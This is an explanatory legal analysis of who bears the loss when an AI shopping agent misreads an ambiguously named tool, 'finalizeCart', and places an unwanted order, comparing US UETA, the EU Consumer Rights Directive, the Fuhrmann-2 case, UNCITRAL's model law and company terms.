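The shop named the tool finalizeCart, and only the shop knew that calling it would charge the card. The shop can also reduce the problem at little cost. Suppose agents call the tool 10,000 times a year and 2% of the calls place unwanted $80 orders, for a total of $16,000. If a clearer name and description take $100 of a developer's time and prevent only a tenth of those orders, users avoid $1,600 in unwanted purchases, whichever agent they use. The shop can respond that it can't test its tools with every agent, and that the call looked like any other order. If shops always paid, agent providers would also have less reason to improve their agents.

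Only the provider can compare the request "Show me my cart" with a call that might spend money. It also decides when its software asks the user, sees mistakes at many shops and can spread losses across its customers. But its precautions may cost more. A prompt before each of the 10,000 calls would take up $3,000 worth of users' time, while a clearer tool name would cost $100. Many users might also approve the prompt without noticing the mistake. The provider can also argue that its model interpreted an ambiguous word reasonably and had no access to the tool's code.

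One argument for making the user bear the loss is that the user chose to delegate and gets the benefit. A business that sends an employee to buy supplies generally has to pay for what the employee orders, even if it is the wrong item. And if users could return anything by blaming the agent, some would do so after simply changing their minds. However, users have only crude ways to protect themselves. Watching the agent doesn't help when a single call places the order, and removing saved cards from every shop gives up much of the convenience of using an agent.

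On balance, the shop should bear the loss when the tool's name was ambiguous and the shop didn't ask for confirmation. The agent's provider has a weaker case than the shop if the tool's description plainly said that it places an order, or if the agent pressed "Pay $80". A user who approved an accurate prompt has little to complain about. Existing law leads to some of these results, but legislators wrote most of it for people who make purchases themselves.

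### Undoing an order under US law

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of 50 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. A program counts as its user's tool, so an order an AI agent sends is normally the user's order.

Section 10 makes an exception for some errors. Under its second paragraph, which the Illinois General Assembly has enacted as *815 ILCS 333/10*, a person can undo the result of an error they made while dealing with someone else's automated system if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, they must promptly tell the other side that they did not intend to be bound, and take reasonable steps to return what they received. They must not have used it or benefited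 from it.

These conditions apply to finalizeCart as follows:

| What happens | Can the user undo the order under the second paragraph? |
|---|---|
| The user clicks "Finalize cart", expecting a preview, and the shop charges the card at once | Probably, if they write to the shop promptly and return the lamp unused |
| The shop shows the order first, and the user presses "Pay $80" without reading | No, because the shop gave them a chance to stop |
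| The user's agent calls finalizeCart, and the shop shows no prompt | Doubtful, because the agent made the error |
| The user's agent calls finalizeCart, then presses "Pay $80" itself | Even more doubtful, because the shop offered a chance to stop, though only the agent saw it |

The official comments on UETA give a confirmation screen as an example of a sufficient opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and explain that the section is meant to encourage such safeguards. The shop is protected no matter how few people read the screen. Suppose shoppers place 1,000 orders, 20 of them unwanted, and a prompt catches 13.6% of the mistakes, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The prompt stops about three unwanted orders. The other 17 are worth roughly $1,380, and the users who placed them lose this way of undoing them. A prompt from the user's own agent that reads "Shall I open your cart for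 review?" should not protect the shop, since it doesn't come from the shop and gives the user no real chance to notice the purchase.

The condition about benefits limits the right to undo some purchases. A buyer who got access to a paid report has benefited, even if they delete it. The comments also rule out undoing a purchase if the item's value changes before the buyer can return it, so a user who discovers a plane ticket after departure could lose their claim.

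The larger doubt is whose error it was. The second paragraph covers an error "made by the individual", which the official comments limit to human error. They treat a program's mistake as a system error, which usually falls under the ordinary law of mistake. A user who clearly asked to see the cart made no error. The user could fairly argue that if the agent's order counts as the user's own act, the agent's error should too, but a court that followed the comments would reject that argument.

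Some commentators read the section more generously. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) treats the shopping agent as the system that must offer a chance to correct mistakes, and the Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view. This reading works best when the user made a mistake in dealing with the agent, such as asking for two lamps instead of one. But the shop would then be in the awkward position of having to take back the goods because the provider failed to offer a chance to correct the mistake.

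Section 10's first paragraph may be more useful, because it covers machines' errors as well as people's. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, the one that followed it can undo an error the procedure would have caught. For example, if a shop agreed to get the user's signed approval for each order but charged a saved card without it, the user could rely on this paragraph even though the agent had misread the tool.

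Otherwise, the user has to rely on the law of mistake. The user generally has to show that they did not bear the risk of the mistake, and that the seller either had reason to know of it or was at fault in causing it. An ambiguous tool name helps the user meet the second requirement, especially if other customers had already complained about finalizeCart.

### The order button in EU law

EU law deals with ambiguous wording more directly. Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive covers online orders that oblige the consumer to pay. Directly before the consumer orders, the trader must clearly show the main features of the product, the total price and the length of any continuing contract. The trader must also ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If ordering involves a button "or a similar function", its label must read only "order with obligation to pay"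 or something equally unambiguous. If the trader does not obtain the acknowledgement or does not label the button properly, the order does not bind the consumer.

*Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a button much like finalizeCart. In July 2018, a customer used Booking.com to reserve four double rooms at a German hotel. The customer clicked "I'll reserve", entered the guests' details and clicked "complete booking", but did not turn up the following May. The hotel's owner, Fuhrmann-2, demanded a cancellation fee of €2,240.

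The local court in Bottrop asked whether to judge the button by its words alone or, as another German court had done, by the whole booking process. The Court of Justice ruled that only the words count. It reasoned that consumers should not have to infer from the circumstances that a click commits them to pay, and that rewording a button is not a significant burden for a business. It left the Bottrop court to decide whether Germans necessarily associate "booking" with payment. If they don't, the label was ambiguous and the customer was not bound. The Bottrop court had already leaned toward finding that they don't, because people also use the word for free reservations.

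A button labelled "Finalize cart" would almost certainly fail this test, because the phrase does not necessarily mean paying. Showing a price or a saved card elsewhere on the page would not fix this. The shopper could still choose to keep the lamp, because Lawyers Week's *CJEU online orders* reports, of a later case, that a consumer may confirm an order that is not binding. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘online order’* reports that in the same case, decided in May 2024, the Court also held that the rule applies when the obligation to pay depends on a later condition. So a button that reserves a lamp and charges the card only if the shopper later collects it would probably need a clear label too.

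The button's wording may matter little for the lamp, because EU consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. That right does not cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the wording mattered much more to the customer in Fuhrmann-2.

### An order without a button

When an agent calls finalizeCart, no one sees an order button. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) finds it unclear whether an agent can acknowledge the obligation to pay on the consumer's behalf or whether a person has to confirm separately.

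The user has a good argument for not being bound. The duty to obtain an explicit acknowledgement applies whether or not there is a button, and a user who asked only to see the cart did not give one. The shop could reply that the agent acknowledged the obligation on the user's behalf when it placed the order, but calling a tool with an ambiguous name is hardly an explicit acknowledgement.

A court might also treat the tool as a "similar function" and apply the Fuhrmann-2 test to its label. It would then have to decide whether the label includes the tool's description or only its name, which is the closest equivalent to the text on a button. A finalizeCart tool described as "Charges the shopper's saved card now" would pass only if the description counts. Counting both seems reasonable, because the agent reads both before it places the order. Even so, a clear label that only the agent reads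 does not show that the user agreed to pay.

If an agent clicks through the shop's pages and presses a button that reads "Pay now", the shop has a stronger case, since it labelled the button correctly and may not know that software pressed it.

Busch suggests building consent requirements into the protocols that agents and shops use, and perhaps requiring a person to confirm purchases above a certain value. He wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to settle whether an agent can acknowledge an obligation to pay. Until then, a shop that wants a binding order would be wise to show the order to a person.

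### UNCITRAL's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and countries may choose whether to enact it. Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person using it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure (UNCITRAL, 2025). This applies even if the outcome was unexpected, so the finalizeCart order would be the user's.

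Under an optional exception to this rule, the shop could not rely on the order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The first condition is probably met when the user asks only to see a cart, although a shop might argue that everybody knows agents make mistakes. The second is harder to meet because the shop receives the same call whether the user wants to buy or to look.

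If the call also contained the user's words, "Show me my cart", the shop should have known that the user had not asked to buy anything. The article could therefore discourage shops from collecting users' requests, since a shop that never sees the request can more easily argue that it had no reason to doubt the order.

The model law leaves consumer protection law in place and does not cover a user's claims against the company that provides the agent. It has had little direct effect so far. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of which countries have enacted its model laws, dated 1 September, does not yet include this one. But it is influencing contract terms. Busch expects the European Commission's model terms for AI contracting to draw on it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), builds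 on it for contracts between businesses.

### Providers' and shops' terms

Companies are using their terms to allocate the loss. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that agent providers disclaim responsibility for purchases from other companies, and that they use confirmation prompts, spending limits and activity logs. It warns that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on the user.

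Shops may do the same. Machine Herald's *Target Rewrites Its Terms So Customers Eat the Cost* (2026), an article written by an AI model, reports that the US retailer Target now treats purchases by shopping agents as "authorized by you". A term like this could help a shop show that the order was the user's. But UETA's section 10 does not let the parties change the law of mistake by agreement, or the right to undo an error under the section's second paragraph. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Commerce* notes that it is also unclear whether a site's terms bind a user who has never seen them.

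Shops also have reason to want better evidence of consent. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* points out that it can be hard to prove afterward what a user authorized, and that the retailer may bear the cost of a disputed purchase in the meantime. A signed approval, such as an AP2 mandate, would make the authorization easier to prove.

Courts and regulators have said little about mistaken purchases by AI agents. In March 2026, a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, but the case concerned whether a shopping agent could use Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes, according to Patel's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*. TechRound reports that the UK's competition authority has said consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. That confirms that users keep their existing rights,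 but it does not establish how those rights apply when the user's own agent makes the mistake.

Few people would go to court over an $80 lamp. A user who finds an unwanted order should tell the shop immediately and leave the lamp in its box, which helps to satisfy UETA's conditions. The user should also save the conversation with the agent, because it may be the only proof that they asked just to see the cart.
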